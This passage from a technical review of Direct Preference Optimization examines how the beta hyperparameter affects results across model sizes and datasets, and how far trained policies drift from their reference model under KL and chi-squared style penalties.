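| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 |

β = 0.01 wins in 12 of the 15 cells, while the winning learning rate varies twentyfold. It tends to fall as the models grow, though it rises first from 0.6B to 1.7B on the overall score. It also depends on what the model is for. At 8B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks is ten times the best one for chat.

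Although β = 0.01 was consistently the best value, it was also the smallest in the grid, so the true optimum could lie lower. Mahadik and colleagues warn against treating 0.01 as the optimum for this reason. However, Tülu's collapse in the older sweep is a reason not to assume that even smaller values would be better.

They also trained each setting with only one random seed. A gap of 295 Elo points is probably too large to be due to the seed, but the order of two neighbouring settings might well change with a different seed.

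### Do good settings transfer?

People often tune on a small model and reuse the setting on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by ranking the nine shared settings at each model size and comparing the rankings. For chat quality, the rankings were fairly similar for the two smallest models, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and the correlations among the three largest were 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that worked well for the small models tended to work poorly for the large ones.

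Regret measures how far a transferred setting falls short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst. The setting that won on all benchmarks at 1.7B had a regret of 1 at 4B, the next size up.

With only nine settings, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and several of these correlations are smaller. The repeated sign across six pairs of models and the size of the regret are stronger evidence against transfer, but both come from single runs that share the same models.

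Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Mahadik and colleagues kept the same SFT models and repeated the nine settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The 0.6B model did best with the same setting as before. All the larger models now did best with β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest values of both in the shared grid. At 8B and 14B, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other.

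The number of training steps may be a cause as well as the preference data. One epoch of UltraFeedback took about 469 steps, less than a quarter of the 2,031 steps on the larger dataset, and a short run often benefits from a higher learning rate because it has less time to learn. Comparing the datasets at equal numbers of steps would separate the two explanations. Someone with a new dataset faces both differences together, and copying a published setting would have failed here whichever explanation is right.

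Liu and colleagues had also used UltraFeedback, but with three epochs and different models, and found that a β of 0.01 or 0.02 worked best. The best β therefore varies even for the same dataset.

### Choosing a setting without finishing every run

Mahadik and colleagues found that picking the run with the lowest validation loss is unreliable. It gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat quality and 0.50 on the static benchmarks. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

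DPO losses at different β aren't comparable, as Kruzhilov's experiments showed, so Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates separately within each β. Even then, the correlation between a low loss and a high overall score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. These values are rough because each comparison involves only a few learning rates, but they give no sign that a low loss reliably predicts a high score.

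Ranking accuracy under the implicit reward has the advantage of not changing when β merely rescales the rewards, but it ordered the learning rates well only for the smaller models. On the training data, the ordering was almost perfect for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations for the three larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. In Liu and colleagues' results, Tülu's reward accuracy also differed little between the run that degenerated (75.0%) and the best run (76.6%).

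Liu and colleagues used validation loss to choose checkpoints only within a single run, where β is constant, which avoids the worst of the problem. A different selection rule could still have shifted their best β by a step.

Choosing settings from partial runs worked better than carrying them over from a smaller model. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated every setting on all benchmarks after 600 steps, about 30% of training, and compared the ranking with the final one. The rank correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that ranked first at step 600 also ranked first at the end, while the setting carried over from 1.7B ranked last. On UltraFeedback, rankings of chat quality at about 30% of training correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85.

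Early rankings can mislead. The 1.7B model's chat ranking on UltraFeedback had a correlation of just 0.08 with the final order at step 96 and 0.72 at step 144. It seems sensible to use partial runs to discard the weakest settings, then finish several of the others.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Chat benchmarks tended to rank the settings similarly, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. Rankings from the static benchmarks were barely correlated, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27, partly because these benchmarks test unrelated abilities. A setting that helps with mathematics may therefore hurt performance on commonsense questions.

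Chat rankings from two AI judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, had correlations of at least 0.90 for every model from 1.7B up, but −0.27 for the 0.6B model. This makes very small models doubtful stand-ins for larger ones, even before considering whether their results transfer. The agreement at larger sizes doesn't rule out a shared bias, such as one toward long answers.

Mahadik and colleagues also used their recorded runs to simulate automatic search methods. With time for eight full runs on each of two workers, a method that predicts promising settings from completed runs beat random search in all four versions of the simulation. With time for only one full run per worker, no method did detectably better than random search, because time usually ran out before there were any useful results to guide the search.

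### A study that found almost no effect

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) got nearly the same accuracy at every β they tested. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. After supervised training, they ran DPO with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.72% with β = 0.1, 89.75% with 0.2 and 89.69% with 0.5. The difference between the highest and lowest accuracy is about 24 answers on a test of about 40,000 question pairs.

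This is weak evidence that β doesn't matter for chat models. The SFT model already scored 89.87%, and the preference pairs contained the same labels it had trained on, so DPO had little room to improve it. Feng and Yang describe the gains from DPO as marginal, and they ran each comparison of training strategies once. A later run from the same SFT model, with the same β of 0.2 and the same learning rate, reached 90.05%, a larger change than varying β produced.

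The task also can't reproduce the overlong answers and failures to stop in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, because the model only chooses between two labels. The loss as Feng and Yang print it contains no reference model, so β there scales the policy's own preference and doesn't limit how far the policy moves from a reference.

Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 lies above the region where other studies found problems. The results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, whose scores also changed by less than a point between 0.1 and 0.05. DPO may well be insensitive to β in one range and very sensitive a few steps below it.

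### Does it matter which beta came first?

A sweep normally trains a fresh copy of the model at each β. But people sometimes change β during training or run DPO a second time, and *The Viscosity of Logic* tests whether the earlier value still affects the model afterward.

The paper first sweeps 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7B models, training each for only 200 steps of four pairs. It then scores the models on a small set of test questions by how much more probable they make a right answer than a wrong one, so a score is positive when the right answer is more probable. Mistral-7B's average score on logic questions is positive only at β of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which the paper interprets as a narrow range of β that works for logic. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stays negative under the reported settings, and Qwen-1.5-7B's scores change smoothly with β.

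The evidence for the band is probably weak. It comes from three logic questions, and at β = 0.01 Mistral gets two of them wrong while a high score on the third pulls the average up to 0.04. The sweep used one seed. Repeating β = 0.01 with five seeds gives an average of 0.29, so the difference between seeds is larger than the differences that define the band.

The same sweep gives another reason to be wary of the training signal. Across the 13 runs of LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score correlated at −0.91, so choosing the run with the widest margin would have favoured worse logic scores. This agrees with what Mahadik and colleagues found for validation loss, though again on three questions.

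In the experiment on path dependence, two groups of Mistral models both finished training at β = 0.01. The first group trained at 0.01 for 200 steps, and the second trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second. Scores on following a required output format were also lower in the second group, at −1.02 compared with −0.76. The paper concludes that training at a higher β causes performance losses that persist after β is reduced, and it advises against starting with a high β and lowering it later.

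The second group also trained for twice as long, and the paper reports no group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01. More DPO can itself do harm, so the lower scores could come from the extra steps alone. The paper instead counts the longer training as support for its conclusion, since more training might have been expected to help. The statistical evidence is also weak. A t-test on the logic scores gives p = 0.032, but a rank test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible for that test with five pairs.

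So path dependence remains possible and would matter for anyone who changes β on a schedule. This experiment doesn't establish it.

### Beta and confident errors

Most sweeps measure the quality of answers but not the model's confidence in them. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counted confident errors, which are wrong answers to factual questions where the answer's tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 95%. These errors matter in practice because many systems use a model's probabilities to decide when a person should check its answer.

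Five base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors on 22,267 questions, and their instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. This comparison covers every change between the base model and the released version, including supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO alone for ten epochs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training and 1,630 after one epoch, so an ordinary short run added almost none. The count then rose to 1,890 after three epochs and 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The error count dropped to 2,137 by the tenth epoch, but accuracy kept falling.

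Huang and colleagues attribute the growth to margins that keep widening because the DPO gradient never quite reaches zero. To test this, they stopped rewarding a pair once βΔ reached a ceiling of at most 3.8, with a lower ceiling where the reference model was uncertain. After eight epochs, this version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than standard DPO, and kept its accuracy at 47.6%. This result reasonably supports their explanation in this model. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under DPO, and the ceiling made little difference to that model.

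A smaller β also tends to produce wider margins, so it might encourage confident errors as extra epochs do. The ten-epoch comparison can't confirm this because it changes the length of training. The margin allowed by the proposed ceiling also depends on β. A limit of 3.8 on βΔ allows a margin of 38 when β is 0.1 and 380 when it is 0.01.

Confident errors are worth checking for before adopting a β near 0.01 for a model that answers factual questions, because a gain in chat ratings could hide them.

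### Why values don't carry over between versions of DPO

The β values above are all for the standard loss, which sums log-probabilities over a whole response. Some versions divide each sum by the number of tokens so that long responses don't dominate. This shrinks the margin, so β has to be larger.

Suppose both responses in a pair have 300 tokens and the margin Δ is 30. With β = 0.02 in the standard loss, βΔ is 0.6. Dividing by length reduces the margin to 0.1, so β must be 6 to give the same 0.6. This is why values such as 5 or 10 are normal in length-normalized methods like SimPO, and they don't mean that the method constrains the model hundreds of times more tightly.

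Copying a β value between the standard and length-normalized losses can ruin a run. With β = 5 in the standard loss, a margin of 1 already reduces the gradient to about 1% of its starting size, so the model learns almost nothing more from that pair. With β = 0.02 in the length-normalized loss, the same 300-token pair would need a total margin in the tens of thousands for the same reduction, so the gradient would almost never become that small.

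β values can't be converted exactly between the standard and length-normalized losses, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differ in length and the normalized loss divides each response's term by its own length. Even within the standard loss, the effect of β = 0.1 can vary considerably with response length. Small changes to each token can add up to a large margin over a reply of several hundred tokens, but not over Feng and Yang's one-word labels.

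Removing the reference also changes the scale of the best β. Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on the same pairs with a loss that used only the policy's log-probabilities, and the best β they found was 100. In the objective behind that loss, β sets the strength of a reward for entropy, meaning how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses, instead of a penalty for distance from a reference. Liu and colleagues think a strong push towards variety helped prevent degeneration. Even so, this model scored 12.84%, and its answers were about twice as long as those of the best DPO model. Using a stronger model as the reference also changed the best β, to 1.0 in the combinations that worked.

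DPO for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, often uses β values in the thousands. The exact log-probability of an image is impractical to compute, so the loss instead compares how accurately the policy and the reference predict the noise added to the chosen and rejected images. The differences in prediction error are small, so β has to be large for the loss to respond to them.

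## Does the DPO loss keep the model close to its reference?

The DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its reference. The loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, and a policy can fit these while shifting most of its probability to other responses. Trained models often stay closer than the loss requires because they start as copies of the reference and train for a limited number of steps.

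### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares only A with B, labelers prefer A 90% of the time, and β = 1. The average loss is then lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.9, so the margin Δ is ln 9, or about 2.2. The table shows two policies with that margin and gives the KL for each in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| | A | B | C | Margin | KL from the reference |
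|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Near policy | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 2.2 | 0.007 |
| Far policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 2.2 | 4.28 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so both reach the lowest possible loss. But the far policy almost never produces C, which the reference produced 98% of the time, and its KL is nearly 600 times that of the other policy. The RLHF objective would penalize that difference heavily.

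Changing β would change the best margin, but the two policies would still have the same loss because the loss has no term for C. At β = 0.1 the best margin is 22, and a policy can reach it with C at 98% or near zero.

The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the implicit reward is right for every response. If the dataset also compared A with C, and labelers split evenly between them, only one policy would minimize the loss, with probabilities of about 0.010 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.989 for C. So DPO matches RLHF when comparisons link all the responses, labels are plentiful and training reaches the exact optimum. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and a preference dataset typically compares only two of them.

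If A wins every comparison with B, even the margin between them has no finite optimum, so β does not regularize the model at all, as the paper that introduced IPO argued.

### Where the loss does act like a KL penalty

Close to the reference, the loss does contain something like the original penalty. For small βΔ,

−log σ(βΔ) ≈ log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The middle term rewards a wider margin and the last one penalizes its square. If both responses in every pair are samples from the reference, the average of Δ² is about four times the KL for small moves. The average loss is then approximately

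log 2 − (β/2) × (average Δ − β × KL).

At the start of such a run, DPO trades margin against KL with the same weight β as in the derivation.

This approximation holds only when the policy stays close to the reference and the pairs are sampled from the reference. The example above violates the second condition, because the reference would produce a pair of A and C about 98 times as often as a pair of A and B. Public datasets whose responses come from other models can violate it too. The squared margin also stops tracking the KL as the policy moves further from the reference.

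### Responses that the reference rarely produces

Sampling the pairs from the reference doesn't fully solve the problem, since a finite dataset will still miss rare responses. Suppose the reference instead gives A and B about half the probability each and C a tiny probability ε. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5 again has a margin of ln 9 and the lowest possible loss, but half of its output is now a response that nobody has labeled. Its KL is approximately

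0.5 × ln(1/ε) − 0.51.

The KL is 6.4 nats if ε is one in a million and 13.3 nats if it is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A policy that reaches the same margin without using C has a KL of 0.37 nats.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. It defines global coverage as the condition that no policy under consideration makes any response more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. The paper proves that if this condition fails, some policy can have nearly correct implicit rewards on the reference's own responses and still have an infinite KL from the reference.

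Their proof also uses three responses, one of which the reference never produces. The policy's implicit rewards for the other two are below the true values by the same small amount δ. This shortfall cancels in the margin, so the policy still fits the preferences perfectly. But it multiplies both probabilities by e^(−δ/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. A shortfall of 0.01 moves about 10% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. A small β therefore makes the policy much more sensitive to errors in the implicit reward.

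The infinite KL is somewhat artificial. A real language model gives every response a non-zero probability, so the KL can be enormous but not infinite. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also doubt that DPO would ever output the policy in the proof. Because the shortfall cancels, the loss alone can't rule that policy out if the model can represent it. The proof doesn't address whether training would reach it from the reference.

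Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the exact RLHF solution has a KL from the reference of at most 2R/β. This limit is loose (20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1, and 200 nats for β = 0.01), but it holds however badly the reward model scores unfamiliar responses. DPO lacks such a limit because its implicit reward is a log-ratio, which is not bounded outside the data.

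The same difference appears in how much data each method needs. RLHF needs the reference to cover only policies within its KL ceiling, while DPO needs it to cover every policy the model could represent. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler class of policies and attributes the difference to DPO's lack of an uncertainty measure.

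The KL in the RLHF objective is called the reverse KL, and it averages over the policy's responses. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the forward KL is also arbitrarily large, even though it averages over the reference's responses and so might seem easier for an offline method to control. Suppose the reference produces a certain response once in 10,000 times, the implicit reward overrates it by 10, and all other rewards are correct. The average squared error is only 0.01, yet at β = 0.1 the forward KL is at least 90 nats.

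### Adding the KL penalty back

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), puts the missing penalty into the loss:

L = L_DPO + λ × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The DPO term still uses the fixed preference pairs. To estimate the KL term, the algorithm samples responses from the policy during training and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. These responses need no labels or reward model. The weight λ is separate from β, so HyPO has one more number to tune.

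They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with two sizes of Pythia, training for one epoch with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL (nats per summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

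HyPO reduced the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and the summaries improved. This is fairly strong evidence that the KL was higher than necessary with β alone. It doesn't establish that HyPO beats a well-tuned DPO run, because a larger β or fewer steps might also have reduced the KL.

The evidence from general chat is weaker. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both HyPO and DPO. HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. But the HyPO run also included a penalty for long answers, so the gain may not come from the KL term.

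HyPO's main drawback is the time it spends generating text during training. The summarization runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and the chat run took 18 hours instead of three. Its summarization win rates were also still lower than PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward model may generalize better, an advantage that a KL penalty can't reproduce.

### Is KL itself too weak a penalty?

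HyPO assumes that KL is the right distance to limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak when all knowledge of the reward comes from a fixed dataset. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who counted confident errors.)

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a huge ratio adds little to the penalty. That is why, at β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 can produce the ratio of 22,000 to 1 mentioned earlier. Such a ratio is reasonable if the reward is right, but if the favoured response never appeared in the data and its estimated reward is wrong, the policy can put most of its probability on a mistake.

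Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = ½ × average over the reference's responses of (π_θ/π_ref − 1)².

In the first example, the near policy has a χ² divergence of about 0.006 and a KL of 0.007, while the far policy has a χ² divergence of about 40 and a KL of 4.28, so χ² penalizes the far policy much more than KL does. Huang and colleagues also show that the square root of one plus the χ² divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow between the reference's responses and the policy's. A χ² penalty therefore discourages the policy from producing responses whose reward estimates could be badly wrong, which reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

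To get a loss like DPO's from another divergence, one needs a formula that recovers the reward from the policy. Many divergences have the form of an average of f(π_θ/π_ref) over the reference's responses, where f is a convex function. Huang and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with showing that, for suitable f, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

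Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a family of methods called f-DPO. The derivative f′, called the link function, replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward. When f(z) = z log z, the divergence is the KL divergence and f-DPO is ordinary DPO.

The formula requires that f′ have no finite value at zero, which stops the optimal policy from cutting a response's probability to exactly zero. χ² alone fails this condition, so Huang and colleagues add it to the KL. Their method, χPO, uses the link function

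φ(z) = z + log z,

and the loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(clip[βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)]),

where z_w and z_l are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The clip operation limits the difference to twice the assumed range of the rewards in either direction. In code this is almost a one-line change to DPO and requires no sampling. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the largest ratio at the optimum falls from the order of 22,000 to the order of 11.

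### An example where DPO follows the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. One is a safe choice with a reward of 0.5, which the reference produces half the time. Two are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and if neither appears in the data, there is no way to tell which is which. The fourth has a reward of 0 and takes the remaining probability.

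Suppose each rare response has a probability of 5% and the learned reward is wrong about which is good. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives the bad rare response a probability of about 94% and the safe response 6%. With the same reward and β, the χPO policy gives them about 26% and 72%. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO.

Raising β makes DPO more cautious here, but it also limits what DPO can learn when the reward is right. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version, no β balances these two effects well. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, a common way to keep the policy near familiar text, doesn't fix the problem in general.

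They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At its best setting, DPO performed about as well as χPO, since the 0.7-point difference is well within the error. But χPO did much less damage when β was too small or training too long. It also stayed closer to the reference at the same β, as expected from adding a second penalty. χPO may therefore offer little gain over carefully tuned DPO, but a large one when a sweep isn't feasible.

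### What other link functions can and can't detect

χPO's link function also breaks the tie between the near and far policies. The far policy makes A 90 times and B 10 times as likely as the reference does. At β = 1, before clipping, the new z term therefore adds 80 to the difference in implicit reward, compared with 1.6 for the near policy. A difference of 80 would mean that labelers practically never choose B, which contradicts the 10% who did.

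The z term helps much less when probability moves to a response outside the data. Suppose the reference splits its probability between A and B, and the policy gives 99% to the unseen C. The ratios for A and B shrink to 0.018 and 0.002, so z adds only 0.016 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers this case only because it assumes that implicit rewards have a limited range for every possible response. Clipping the loss can't enforce that limit, because it acts only on pairs in the dataset.

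The forward KL has roughly the opposite strengths. Its link function is −1/z, which changes rapidly when a ratio becomes small. In the case just described, the difference in implicit reward would be 444, so the loss would respond strongly to the policy's very low probabilities for A and B. For the far policy in the first example, the difference would be only 0.09. The choice of divergence affects which departures from the reference change the loss, but every method in this family evaluates only the responses in the dataset.

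χPO's guarantee has other conditions too. The model must be able to represent the optimal policy, and preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The best β also depends on how well the reference covers the policy one hopes to match, which is unknown in practice. In return, the amount of data that χPO needs depends on the coverage of that one policy, while DPO needs good coverage of all of them.

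### When the model can't represent the optimum

The equivalence of DPO and RLHF also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A language model has a fixed number of parameters, so it may be unable to represent the exact optimum π*. The two methods can then converge to different approximations, even with plentiful data.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. DPO corresponds to minimizing the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Both measure how far the trained policy is from the optimal policy, not from the reference.

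For example, suppose the optimal policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the model can represent only an even policy, with a third on each response, or a concentrated one, with 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Minimising the forward KL selects the even policy, which scores 0.32 against 1.24 for the concentrated one. Minimising the reverse KL selects the concentrated policy, which scores 0.58 against 0.68 for the even one. The forward KL mainly penalises missing a good response, so in this case minimising it selects a policy that produces the poor middle response a third of the time.

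Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which targets the reverse KL without reinforcement learning. The version with a reward model draws several responses per prompt from the SFT model and computes two distributions over them, one from the policy's log-ratios and one from the rewards. Training then minimizes the KL from the first to the second. They report better results than with DPO and PPO in summarization, dialogue and instruction following. Because the samples come from the SFT model and not the current policy, EXO can still miss responses that the SFT model rarely produces.

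Gopalan and colleagues show that a limited model can make DPO move in the wrong direction. They describe DPO as finding the reward function closest to the true one that the model can express, with each type of comparison weighted by its frequency in the dataset. If the model can't express the true reward, the result depends on which pairs people compared.

Their example has three equally likely responses, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter. Changing this parameter raises the probability of the middle response and lowers that of the best one, or the reverse. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and the worst response, DPO can fit them only by making the middle one more likely. At β = 2, the middle response's probability rises to 51% and the best one's falls to 19%, which lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.88. If most comparisons are between the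 best and the middle response, DPO raises the average reward to 2.09.

The KL in the bad case is only 0.08, so the policy becomes worse while staying close to its reference. Every response has a reference probability of one third, so coverage is excellent. Song and colleagues' result that global coverage is enough for DPO doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses, which the one-parameter policy can't achieve.

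Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset its own adjustable offset δ:

L = −log σ(βΔ + δ_w − δ_l) + λ × penalty.

The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the model can't represent. The penalty keeps the offsets in directions that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change the RLHF solution. AuxDPO adds two variables per pair, and computing the penalty requires the reference model's gradients on the responses.

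On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. The AuxDPO gain is surprisingly large for a change to the loss on general preference data, and it needs independent replication. The theory behind AuxDPO is also accurate only for large β, where the policy barely moves from the reference, while most chat models are trained with values of 0.1 or less.

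### What restrains the policy in practice

The starting point of training rules out many of the bad solutions. In the first example, suppose A, B and C each have a separate adjustable score, and the policy converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax. Plain gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the margin reaches ln 9, the probabilities are about 0.030, 0.003 and 0.967, and the KL is 0.016. Training ends close to the near policy, even though the far policy has the same loss.

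This protection weakens as the margin grows. With the same labels and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 22. A policy that follows the same path to that point gives A a probability of 99.8% and has a KL of 4.6. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further, but only if training lasts long enough. If training stopped at a margin of 5, the KL would be 0.18. The learning rate and the number of steps can thus matter as much as β.

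The summarization experiments support this. With β fixed at 0.05, Huang and colleagues' DPO win rate fell from 55.8% after one epoch to 38.0% after four. When Song and colleagues trained the larger Pythia model for five epochs, DPO moved further from the reference than HyPO did. The nominal KL strength in these DPO runs never changed, so a β that works for one epoch may be too small for a longer run. (The next section covers how far such models drift and when their quality falls.)

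Shared parameters also limit how freely the policy can move. A language model has no separate score for each response, so an update on one pair changes the probabilities of many other responses, including unlabeled ones. This can help. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 responses described by 16 features, the data covered only half of the responses and excluded the best one, but DPO still learned from the features to make the best response more likely. The preferred responses in the data became less likely at the same time, so a fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't always a bad sign.

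In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality. This result probably depends on the policy's setup. If each response had its own softmax score and all the scores started equal, plain gradient descent couldn't raise that average, because every update raises one labeled response's score by as much as it lowers another's.

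Sharing can also spread mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and moves most of that probability to a bad response outside it. This happens because the model can express only two reward functions, and each ranks an unseen response highest. A language model can express far more than two, but the rewards it assigns to unseen responses still depend on what it has learned to treat as similar. The loss doesn't cover those responses unless someone adds them to the data or samples them during training.

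## How far do trained models drift, and when does it hurt?

Published DPO runs have ended with a KL divergence of 7 to 69 nats from their reference model, measured over whole responses. As the KL grows, quality tends to rise and then fall, but the turning point depends on the model, the task and the loss. Figures are also hard to compare across papers because some curves labelled "KL" measure something else.

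### Estimating realized KL

The exact KL is a sum over every possible response, so researchers estimate it by averaging the log-ratios of responses sampled from the policy. This estimate is unbiased but can be noisy, and it can even be negative, which the true KL never is.

Suppose the reference gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and the KL is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. An estimate of the KL from a single response sampled from the policy is 0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 one time in ten.

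In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the noise in KL estimates for a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and found a KL of 6.76 nats. The estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 nats with one response per prompt and 0.05 with ten. If the errors are independent across prompts, an estimate from a single response is typically off from the average by about 3.6 nats. With 256 prompts and one response to each, a common size for an experiment, the error would be about 0.2 nats. Longer responses probably make the estimate noisier.

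Amini and colleagues also propose a less noisy estimate. It keeps the sampled text, but at each position it uses the exact KL between the two models' distributions over the next token. This removes the noise from scoring only the token the policy drew, and the result can't be negative. It lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with little extra computation.

Many RLHF libraries use a different correction, which adds π_ref/π_θ − 1 to each log-ratio. This makes every term non-negative, but if the policy samples a response that is 1,000 times more likely under the reference, the added term is 999. In the film-review experiment, such responses were often negative reviews, which were still likely under the reference. This correction gave an estimate of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, much worse than no correction.

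Comparisons of drift also depend on the unit. Kruzhilov reports KL per token, while Song and colleagues report it per summary. A KL of 0.81 nats per token adds up to 243 nats over a 300-token answer, and 45 nats over a 50-token summary is 0.9 per token. Reported figures of 0.81 and 45 can therefore describe similar drift. Whole-response KL also grows with length, so when DPO makes answers longer, part of the increase in KL may come from the extra text.

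Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), its KL from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16. N would have to be at least 2,300 to reach the 6.76 nats of the film-review model, and at least about 10²⁰ to reach the 45 nats of Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model. Much of the drift in a run like that probably has little to do with picking better responses.

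### KL curves drawn from dataset responses

Sampling new responses takes time, so some papers measure KL divergence on responses already in the dataset. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots it for the chosen responses in held-out UltraFeedback pairs. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots separate KL curves for chosen and rejected responses.

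These curves measure the policy on particular texts, which it may never write itself. In the earlier example, half of the policy's output was an unlabeled response C. If the reference produced C once in a million times, the KL was 6.4 nats, but the log-ratio was only −0.1 for the chosen response and −2.3 for the rejected one. Averaging either log-ratio over the dataset would have missed nearly all of the drift.

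If the SFT model learned from the chosen responses, they resemble its own samples, so the negative of the average log-ratio on them approximates the forward KL.

### The hump in summarization

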